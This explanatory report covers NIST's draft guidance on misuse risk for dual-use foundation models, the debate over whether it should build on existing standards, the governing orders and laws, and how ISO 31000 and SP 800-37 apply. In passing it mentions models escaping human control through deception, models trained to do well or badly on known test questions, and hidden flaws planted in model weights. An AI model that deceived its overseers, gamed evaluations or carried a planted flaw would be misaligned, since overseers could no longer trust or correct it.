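# How US federal guidance on AI misuse relates to existing standards and risk frameworks

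## The draft misuse guidance and the complaint that it ignored existing standards

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It advises companies that develop the most capable AI models on how to keep people from using them to cause deliberate harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Between the two, the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, complained that the first draft made no use of the risk standards that companies already follow.

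### NIST and its AI centre

NIST researches measurement and helps industry write technical standards, but it does not regulate AI companies. The NIST team that wrote AI 800-1 has had three names, all of which appear in documents readers are likely to need.

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the name on both drafts. On 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST (2025). By November 2026 it was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still works on misuse risks. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing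 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

"Super intelligence" in that name means artificial intelligence, not a machine smarter than people. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Agencies still complied quickly, and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the rush at NASA, based on internal documents and recordings. The bank regulator OCC (2026) now has a framework for examining "Super Intelligence" in banks, a term it uses for things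 like fraud detection and customer service. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in "What's In A Name?", noted that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

In a federal document from late 2026, "SI system" means an AI system of any strength, so a search for "AI" will miss some of the newest drafts. NIST (2026) has also started a new numbered series, SP 2400, for this material. Some older titles remain in use. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) now has the new term as its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

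### What the guidance asks of developers

AI 800-1 goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable developers to carry out red-teaming, meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm or fail. These were to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of "dual-use foundation models". The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) places the first draft among five products that the Commerce Department announced on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day mark. Both drafts also name a statute as their basis, the National AI Initiative Act. (They cite it as Title 14 of the US Code; the section is in Title 15.)

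The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in many contexts. Such a model generally learns by self-supervision, which means that the training signal comes from the data themselves and not from human labels. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A developer can check most of the definition from the model's design, but has to test how well the model performs dangerous tasks, which is one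 reason so much of the guidance is about measurement.

Both drafts of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024, 2025) address misuse risk, which is the likelihood and size of the harm that someone could deliberately do with a model. This includes present harms, such as sexual images of children or of real people who never consented, and possible future ones. The 2024 draft excludes bias, discrimination and false output, and the 2025 draft also excludes accidents. Both are written mainly for the initial developer, the company that trains the model.

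The core of each draft is a list of seven objectives. The wording changed between the drafts while the order stayed the same.

| | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk | Works out before training who might misuse the model, and how |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk | Decides which safeguards the expected capabilities will need, and sets aside time and money |
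| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Guards the model's weights (its trained parameters) against intruders and insiders |
| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Tests dangerous capabilities and has red teams attack the safeguards |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Releases the model only with safeguards that match the risk |
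| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse | Watches for misuse after release and acts on it |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices | Tells the public or selected parties how it manages the risk |

The draft suggests practices for reaching each objective. For each practice, it gives recommendations on doing it well and examples of documentation that would show it was done. A developer may replace any practice with another, in which case the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests comparable documentation and a reason why the substitute works at least as well. This is the most useful provision in the document for a company that already follows another standard, because it lets the company meet an objective with procedures it already has.

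### Two drafts and no final version

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft is much longer as a result. It adds one appendix on methods of measuring misuse risk, one that applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse, and one that applies it to cyber misuse.

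The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft asked developers to set a level of risk they would not accept for each threat. The second draft instead asks them to match expected capabilities with suitable safeguards, taking their own risk tolerance into account. Developers can follow this advice more easily, but it is harder to hold them to it. Both drafts say that a developer whose model is safe only as long as it stays secret should adjust or halt development until it has the risk of theft under control.

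The institute also became more candid about what developers can achieve. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) had asked it to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The institute did not use such labels in the second draft, but it acknowledged in a footnote that developers may not be able to fully meet some objectives given the state of the science.

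NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the main basis for the guidance, but the statute behind it remained. The comment period stayed open, and the Institute for Security and Technology submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 14 March, a day before the deadline.

No final version followed. As of 6 December 2026, the second draft was the last entry for AI 800-1 on the centre's news list, although NIST had since published later numbers in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calling the draft an active initiative as of August 2025, but nothing on the centre's list supports that. AI 800-1 is best treated as a draft that NIST has neither completed nor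 replaced as a whole.

The current document most similar to the draft misuse guidance (800-1) is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announces draft SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. Despite the similar number, SP 2400-801 covers a much narrower subject than 800-1, one that falls mostly under 800-1's fourth objective, measurement.

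### Standards, guidance, frameworks, profiles and controls

People in this field use "standard" loosely, and part of the quarrel over AI 800-1 comes from that.

A voluntary consensus standard is one that a private or international standards body develops through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The best-known such body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). "Consensus" refers to how members agree on the text and does not guarantee that the text is good. In a 2026 report on evaluating whether AI standards achieve their goals, NIST describes the American approach to standards as led by the private sector.

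Federal guidance is advice that a US agency publishes and that nobody has to follow unless another law or a contract says so. The agency may consult widely, as NIST did with its 70-odd commenters, but it alone decides what the text says. Guidance can still carry weight. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that regulators, agencies and plaintiffs could come to judge a company's diligence by one NIST draft, even though it is nonbinding.

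The other terms describe what a document does, whoever wrote it. A framework covers the whole job of managing a kind of risk, including who is responsible, what to assess and what to do about the findings. A profile selects and adapts parts of an existing framework for one technology or sector. The draft that Crowell & Moring discuss is a profile that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST organises it around three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and stopping attacks that use AI.

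A control is a single safeguard, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to a model's weights. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53. An overlay is a set of changes that adapts such a catalogue to one kind of system, and NIST is preparing overlays for AI. A crosswalk is a table that shows which parts of two documents correspond, without changing either one.

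### The Chamber's letter

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 9 September 2024, the last day for comments on the first draft. The Chamber praised NIST's earlier work on AI but argued that Executive Order 14110 required guidelines that promote "consensus industry standards" and guidance on how to conduct red-teaming, and that the draft supplied neither. It named four documents as examples of the standards it said NIST had failed to use.

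SP 800-37 is NIST's procedure for deciding how sensitive an information system is, choosing and testing controls for it, and having a senior official accept the remaining risk before the system goes into use. ISO 31000 is an international standard with guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's voluntary 2023 framework for the risks of AI systems. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), published as SP 800-218, is NIST's set of practices for building software securely.

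Only ISO 31000 is a consensus standard in the strict sense. The other three are federal guidance from NIST itself, so the complaint is mostly that NIST ignored its own publications. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to one of those three, the AI RMF, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0.

Whether the order, or any other law, obliged NIST to use these documents is a separate legal question. The charge that the draft ignored them goes too far, at least for the AI RMF, since the U.S. AI Safety Institute presented the first draft as building on that framework. But the letter made a modest request, that NIST clarify how the draft related to the guidance the order required. The request was fair on practical grounds, because a company that already ran its security under SP 800-37 and its software development under the SSDF would have had to work out for itself which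 of the seven objectives it had partly met.

The complaint about red-teaming is weaker. The first draft has nine red-teaming recommendations, including that red teams should be independent of the developer and should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. However, the recommendations cover how to set up a red team and interpret its results, and do not include a step-by-step test procedure.

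The rest of the letter has received less attention but had more effect on the second draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the first draft placed all the responsibility on model developers and left out the other companies involved. The second draft adds a section on eight other groups, from cloud providers to users. The Chamber also wanted NIST to consider only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. A sister agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had taken that approach in its report on models whose weights anyone can download. The first draft told developers in only one recommendation to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker, while the second includes marginal risk in its stated scope. The second draft does not directly address a related request to judge AI against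 the human systems it replaces and to weigh the benefits that restrictions would forfeit.

The Chamber feared that the criteria would cut companies off from state-of-the-art open models, and NIST says it revised the text to make it proportionate and useful for developers who release their weights. The Chamber also worried that publishing documentation would expose sensitive security details. The second draft allows developers to keep records internally or to share sensitive parts only with national security authorities. Because so many others commented, it is impossible to tell how much the Chamber influenced these changes.

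NIST's published list of changes does not mention the four standards. The second draft refers to several NIST documents, including the SSDF, but has no crosswalk, or table of correspondences. The only crosswalk the Chamber had requested was between the draft and the report on open models.

NIST could have written its misuse guidance as a profile of an existing framework, but it wrote a free-standing document. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) records that, on the day NIST announced the first draft, it also released the final version of a profile that adapts the AI RMF to generative AI. NIST finalised a similar profile of the SSDF. Anyone who drafts, comments on or has to apply the next piece of guidance will need to decide which provisions of the existing standards to adopt unchanged, what to write new because no standard contains it, and whether to connect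 the two through a profile, an overlay, a crosswalk or a plain reference.

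## Check what the law says about using consensus standards

Since the 1990s, Congress has required federal agencies to prefer standards from private standards bodies over standards they write for their own use. That law is the best legal support for the general idea that NIST should build on what already exists, though the Chamber did not cite it in its letter. The law gives much weaker support for the four documents that the Chamber named.

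### The 1995 Act and Circular A-119

Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out their policy objectives or activities. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and must take part in their work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. Congress defined technical standards as technical specifications "and related management systems practices". Including management practices extends the definition to documents like ISO 31000, which sets no product specifications.

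An agency may use other standards if using consensus standards would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". The agency head must then explain the reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which summarises the explanations for Congress every year.

*OMB Circular A-119*, which the Office of Management and Budget last revised in January 2016, gives agencies detailed instructions on using consensus standards. The Circular is older than the Act, which turned its policy into law. It defines "impractical" broadly, covering any standard that would fail to meet the agency's needs, would be infeasible, ineffective or inefficient, or would be more burdensome or less useful than another standard. The agency makes that judgement itself. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, it may write its own. But if a standards body is likely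 to finish a suitable one in time, the agency should wait and join that work, or at least follow its progress.

"Use" is also broad. An agency uses a standard by incorporating it in whole, in part or by reference. NIST could therefore have taken the general steps of risk management from ISO 31000 and written only the parts about AI models.

Agencies send their explanations to NIST by 31 December each year, covering decisions from the previous fiscal year, and NIST passes them on to OMB. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) continues a series that began in 1997. NIST therefore helps run the policy that a critic would accuse it of neglecting, so it has good reason to explain its own choices carefully.

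OMB states that the Circular creates no enforceable rights against the government and no new grounds for judicial review. A company that thinks an agency has overlooked a standard can say so in its comments, but it cannot sue under the Circular. The Circular's duty also applies only to federal agencies, so state AI laws and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 do not change it.

### Only one of the four documents qualifies

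To count as a voluntary consensus standard, a document must come from a process that has five attributes listed by OMB. NIST staff usually write a draft of their guidance, collect public comments and revise it. This process partly meets some of the five requirements.

| Attribute | What OMB expects of a standards body | NIST's usual process for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms, under transparent procedures | Anyone may comment on a draft, but NIST writes it |
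| Balance | Many kinds of parties are involved and no single interest dominates the decisions | NIST alone decides |
| Due process | Public procedures, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts | NIST announces drafts and comment periods, but does not have to settle disputes between commenters |
| Appeals | Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure | Commenters have no such appeal before publication |
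| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity | NIST considers the comments but does not need the commenters to agree |

OMB adds the condition that if a standard includes patented technology, the body's policies must make that technology available to users on non-discriminatory terms, either royalty-free or at a reasonable price.

By this test, the Act favours only ISO 31000 among the four documents. NIST's three may be better for the purpose, but the Act does not require agencies to prefer them. SP 800-37 is close to what OMB calls a "government-unique standard", one that the government develops for its own use and that private companies generally follow only if they have to. Agencies are supposed to rely on such standards as little as possible. The AI RMF and the SSDF fit that label less well, since NIST wrote both for organisations outside government too.

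Even ISO 31000 has a practical drawback under the Circular. OMB asks agencies to consider whether the people affected can easily obtain a standard, including what a copy costs. ISO charges for its standards, while NIST's publications are free. A small developer would notice the expense, though OMB says that a charge alone is not a sufficient reason to reject a standard.

### Public comment and wide adoption

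The Chamber could reply that NIST's frameworks are industry standards in practice, whatever they are called, because they went through long public comment and many companies follow them.

The first half of this reply does not help much, because AI 800-1 has also been through two drafts and public comment. The AI RMF went through more than one draft with industry comment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter cites its own comments on the second draft from September 2022. But if public comment were enough to make a NIST document a consensus standard, the misuse guidance would be close to being one too.

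Adoption is the better argument. OMB tells agencies to weigh, among other factors, how common a standard is in the marketplace and whether other agencies already use it for a similar purpose. Where consensus standards are impractical, agencies should consider other standards that are "widely utilized in the marketplace" before they turn to a government-unique one. A commenter could use that passage to make a respectable case for the AI RMF, but it would be something of a stretch, because OMB explains the passage mainly as making room for private-sector standards developed outside the formal consensus process, and the government wrote the AI RMF. The Chamber also gave no figures on how many companies follow the documents it named.

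The legal complaint therefore applies only to ISO 31000. The other complaint, that NIST did not show how its own documents fit together, is practical and does not depend on the 1995 Act. A commenter can still fairly cite OMB's Circular in support of it, because the policy's goals include lower compliance burdens.

A comment along these lines will be most useful if it names the draft provision and the clause of the existing standard that could replace it, and explains why that clause would work at least as well. If the standard is still being written, the comment should also give its expected publication date, because OMB instructs agencies to wait for standards that are likely to be ready in time.

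### Does the duty cover voluntary guidance?

All this assumes that the Act applies to a document like AI 800-1. NIST is not using the document to buy anything or regulate anyone, and the two legal texts leave real doubt about whether the duty to use consensus standards still applies in that case.

The wording of the Act suggests that it covers NIST's advice for AI developers. Congress referred to agencies' "policy objectives or activities" without limiting these to procurement and regulation. OMB's definition of a standard includes guidelines. In one passage of the Circular, OMB says that agencies must use consensus standards in their "regulatory, procurement, and program activities", and its definition of use extends to "other mission-related activities". Publishing advice for AI developers is plainly part of NIST's mission.

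Other parts of the Office of Management and Budget's text suggest that its policy does not cover AI 800-1. The sentence that opens its policy on using standards mentions only "procurement and regulatory activities". Its reporting procedures mention guidance documents once or twice but otherwise deal with regulations and procurements. Agencies are supposed to avoid government-unique standards, which are defined as standards for the government's own use. AI 800-1 is advice for private companies, so it is hard to see it as a government-unique standard. It is also hard to see NIST as "using" a technical standard when it suggests practices that a developer may replace with others.

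The second reading fits the Circular's procedures better, though the first fits the statute's wording. The choice between them probably matters little for AI 800-1. If the duty applied, NIST could say that ISO 31000 is inadequate on its own because it is too general to guide a developer on how to test a model for help with weapons or when to withhold a release. The Chamber named no consensus standard written for the misuse of advanced models. NIST could also point out that OMB prefers standards that specify the result and leave the method open, roughly as the draft does with its objectives and replaceable practices.

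A drafter can easily avoid the question of whether the duty applies by acting as if it does. OMB asks agencies to identify in rulemaking notices the standards they considered, and to explain any choice of a government-unique standard over a consensus one. A similar paragraph in the guidance would have answered much of the Chamber's first complaint. It would also help another agency that later copies the guidance into a regulation or a contract, because that agency would clearly be under the duty and would need the same explanation.

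### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

The Chamber relied instead on section 4.1(a) of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The section has two main clauses, and the Chamber's argument works only if both apply to the same document.

Clause (i) called for guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". It listed three pieces of work: a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, and an initiative on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. Clause (ii) called for the guidelines on red-teaming. It also called for work to coordinate or develop guidelines for assessing dual-use foundation models and managing their safety, security and trustworthiness, and to help make testing environments available.

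These tasks are quite close in subject to what NIST produced, which includes the profiles, the misuse guidance and Dioptra, free software for testing how well a model withstands attacks.

| Clause of section 4.1(a) | Task | NIST's response |
|---|---|---|
| (i)(A) | Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) |
| (i)(B) | Companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | Profile of the SSDF (SP 800-218A) |
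| (i)(C) | Initiative on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | Evaluation work, with no single document |
| (ii) and (ii)(A) | Guidelines for red-teaming, and for assessing and managing dual-use foundation models | AI 800-1 |
| (ii)(B) | Testing environments | Dioptra |

The phrase about consensus standards is in clause (i), but the U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of AI 800-1 cites clause (ii) as its authority and quotes the wording on managing dual-use models. The Chamber had also quoted clause (ii), but only its opening sentence on red-teaming, leaving out the words right after it that best describe AI 800-1.

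NIST did build on existing frameworks where the order directed it to. Its two profiles extend half of the items on the Chamber's list. "Promoting" consensus standards also requires less than the Chamber assumed, because an agency can do it by writing guidance that a standards body later adopts, without using any existing standard.

This answers the legal question well but the substantive one only partly. Clause (ii) did not stop NIST from drawing on existing standards, and the words "coordinating or developing" allowed it to work with guidelines from others. The second draft moves a little in this direction by suggesting that organisations consider its objectives together with the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessments.

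### Authority since January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14179, issued within days and published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Both clauses of section 4.1(a) are therefore no longer in force. Interpreting them still helps to explain the two drafts, but they cannot oblige NIST to put anything in a third.

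In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cited as its authority the National AI Initiative Act, which is still law, and a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. In that memorandum, President Biden told the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. President Trump issued his own memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, in June 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on the 2024 memorandum should first check whether it is still in effect.

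The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST new work without new legal duties. A law firm's summary, *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation*, lists a revision of the AI RMF among the plan's recommendations, along with regular meetings at NIST's AI centre on how to evaluate AI systems. Federal regulators were to explore using such evaluations when applying existing law to AI. This suggests that the government still wanted NIST to produce frameworks and measurement methods, but it doesn't settle whether standards bodies should develop them.

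The 1995 Act and Circular A-119 do not depend on any of these orders, and NIST was still reporting under both in October 2025. They are the strongest legal basis for arguing that the next piece of guidance should use consensus standards.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 covers testing advanced models before release and calls for two things within 60 days.

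The first is a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations and sets the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models meet that threshold. The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access. The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

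Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department led the work through NIST. Under the new order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead, and NIST is one of several bodies they consult. The word "standards" appears in the order only as part of NIST's name. The new order is also narrower, since its benchmarks cover cyber capabilities but not biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security, and notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

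The administration met the 1 August deadline but did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports one provision, which states that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

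In early September, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework. A coalition from the left and right called for its publication, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that large companies had read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models it covers as an open question. The Information (November 2026), in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

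Comparing the framework with a standard requires comparing their provisions, but outsiders have only the order's outline and a few press reports. They cannot tell whether the framework incorporates a consensus standard, repeats one in different words or contradicts one, and a developer cannot work out whether its existing tests would satisfy the government. From what is public, the process also seems to do poorly on OMB's criteria for a consensus standard, because its procedures are not transparent and, if Stan is right about the preview, participation was uneven. This is not a breach in itself, since the administration never presented the framework as a consensus standard, but it is a reason not to treat the framework as one.

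The 1995 Act might still apply to the framework, for the reasons that made AI 800-1 a doubtful case. The argument would be stronger than it was for AI 800-1 if the framework is less voluntary than it looks. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system, and the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The closer the arrangement comes to regulation, the more clearly OMB's policy covers it. If the agencies think they adopted a government-unique standard in place of a consensus standard in August 2026, they must send NIST an explanation by 31 December. That explanation may take a while to become public, because NIST published the reports for fiscal year 2024 only in October 2025.

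Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might help an attacker. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish the rules around them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they face a review. Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outsiders could then at least compare those criteria with the existing standards,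 even if the benchmarks stayed secret.

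## Read the general risk standards: ISO 31000 and NIST SP 800-37

ISO 31000 and SP 800-37 are the most general documents on the Chamber's list, and neither is about AI. ISO 31000 covers risks of every kind in 16 pages, while SP 800-37 covers the security and privacy risks of information systems in 183 pages. A company could follow both carefully and still give little attention to the misuse of its models.

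ISO 31000 and NIST SP 800-37 treat the following hypothetical case very differently. A customer with a valid, paid account asks a company's AI model to improve ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model works normally and gives good advice, and the customer uses the improved program against a hospital. Nobody has stolen the model, altered it or shut it down, but its developer has contributed to serious harm.

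### How ISO 31000 works

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad. The chance that a model sells twice as well as planned is therefore a risk, and so is the chance of a lawsuit. AI 800-1 instead limits misuse risk to harm, whether or not the harm affects the developer's objectives.

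ISO 31000 consists of eight principles, advice on making risk management part of running an organisation, and a process, which is the part to compare with AI 800-1. ISO describes the process as a sequence but expects organisations to repeat steps as they learn more.

Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides what its risk management will cover and studies its context, including the law, technology, its own strategy and culture, and the expectations of people outside it. It then sets risk criteria, which state how much and what type of risk it may take relative to its objectives. The organisation chooses these criteria itself, but should consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders.

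How the company assesses the ransomware case depends mostly on this first step. If its only objectives are revenue and a good reputation, the attack on the hospital matters to it as bad publicity and a possible lawsuit. If public safety is also an objective, the harm to patients matters in its own right.

The next step is to identify risks. ISO 31000 says an organisation should include risks "whether or not their sources are under its control", which covers the customer with the ransomware. The company also has to look for signs of emerging risks and consider its assessors' biases. A team that did this properly would probably think of malware, since ISO 31000 isn't limited to risks that involve a security breach.

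The company then analyzes the risks by estimating how likely each event is, how serious the consequences would be and how well its existing controls work. ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, so training a model to refuse requests for malware counts as one. ISO 31000 does not prescribe a method of analysis, but its bibliography lists IEC 31010, a companion standard on techniques. ISO 31000 says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining several techniques. This advice is reasonable, but it does not explain how a developer can find out whether its model makes ransomware more effective.

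The company then evaluates the risk by comparing the results with its criteria. It may decide to do nothing more, analyse the risk further, keep its existing controls, consider treating the risk or reconsider its objectives. ISO lists seven ways to treat a risk, which the company can combine.

| Treatment in ISO 31000 | A possible use in the ransomware case |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Do not release the model, or leave out its coding features |
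| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Release the model with fewer restrictions to attract customers |
| Remove the source of the risk | Close the accounts of customers who ask for malware |
| Change the likelihood | Train the model to refuse, and check who the customers are |
| Change the consequences | Warn likely victims and security firms about new malware quickly |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance against lawsuits |
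| Retain the risk by informed decision | Release the model as planned and record the reasons |

Insurance protects the company's finances but not the hospital. Under the standard, a company that counted only its own losses could still judge insurance an effective risk treatment.

After treatment, the company checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable and treats it again if not. It should monitor and review every stage of the process, and record and report the results. Under ISO 31000, the company decides how much to report and to whom, whereas AI 800-1 has a separate objective on disclosing how a developer manages misuse risk.

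### Certification and the coming revision

ISO 31000 makes recommendations but sets no requirements. ISO states on its page for the standard that organisations cannot use it for certification, though it can guide internal and external audits. A regulator or customer therefore learns fairly little from a company's statement that it follows ISO 31000. They would learn more from the company's risk criteria and treatment plan, both of which the standard recommends preparing.

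ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in 2023 but now lists it as a standard to be revised. Work on the revision began on 11 October 2024, according to *Risk management*, the project page of the German standards body, DIN. The committee-draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment on an early text, closed on 1 March 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's page, also titled *Risk management*. The 2018 edition remains current until ISO publishes the third edition, so anyone who cites ISO 31000 in guidance or a comment should give the year.

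It is unclear whether the new edition will change whose risks count. ISO's page for the draft still uses the 2018 summary, which describes guidelines on managing "risk faced by organizations". But ISO lists a working group on societal risk management under the committee in charge, and ISO's *Management System to address risks and opportunities* describes a planned standard, ISO 31011, that would distinguish risks that organisations face, risks that they cause, and risks that society faces. The ransomware case belongs mainly to the second kind. ISO 31011 is at an early stage, and ISO plans it as general guidance that will not prescribe specific tools or methods.

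### The seven steps of SP 800-37

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) is the second revision of SP 800-37. OMB Circular A-130 requires agencies to follow it, but private companies may choose whether to use it.

| Step | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate, assesses risk across the organisation and draws the boundary of the system |
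| Categorize | Rates the harm that would follow if the system or its information lost confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Select | Chooses controls and adapts them to the system |
| Implement | Puts the controls in place and describes how it uses them |
| Assess | Checks whether the controls work as intended and meet the requirements |
| Authorize | Has a senior official decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
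| Monitor | Keeps checking the controls, watches for changes and reports on the state of the system |

After completing the first step, an organisation can take the others in a different order or return to them. For example, it might repeat the categorisation step after a major change to a system.

#### How an organisation categorises a system

Information is confidential if only authorised people can see it. It has integrity if nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and it is available if people can use it when they need it. For each type of information in the system, the organisation rates the harm that losing each property would cause as low if it is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic.

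A developer might rate its model service as follows.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High, because a thief could remove the safeguards | High, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw | Moderate, because customers rely on the service |
| Customers' conversations | Moderate, because they contain private and business information | Low | Low |
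| Published user manual | Low, because it is already public | Moderate, because false instructions could mislead users | Low |

For most federal systems, the highest rating in the table becomes the rating of the whole system, so the system here is rated high. NIST calls this the high-water mark. National security systems keep separate ratings for the three properties.

#### How it chooses controls from SP 800-53

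NIST groups the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue into 20 families, including access control, incident response and supply chain risk management. No system needs every control, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, contains ready-made selections called baselines. Three are security baselines, one for each rating, and the fourth is for privacy. The organisation tailors the appropriate baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls, sometimes with the help of an overlay.

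NIST also allows an organisation to choose its own controls without starting from a baseline. It recommends this for highly specialised systems, such as weapons or medical devices, where removing unsuitable controls from a baseline would take more work than choosing suitable ones. An advanced model might qualify, although the data centre that runs it has much in common with any other.

#### How an official accepts the remaining risk

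Controls never remove all risk, and SP 800-37 makes one senior manager, the authorizing official, responsible for what remains. The official reviews the security and privacy plans, the assessment results, and a list of unsolved problems with dates for fixing them. If the official finds the remaining risk acceptable, they accept it on the organisation's behalf by signing an authorization to operate the system.

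ISO 31000 also assigns responsibility by making top management accountable and having organisations name the people who own each risk. But it has no equivalent of SP 800-37's authorization, a single recorded decision that a system may operate. For a company about to release a model, authorization is perhaps the most useful part of SP 800-37 to adopt.

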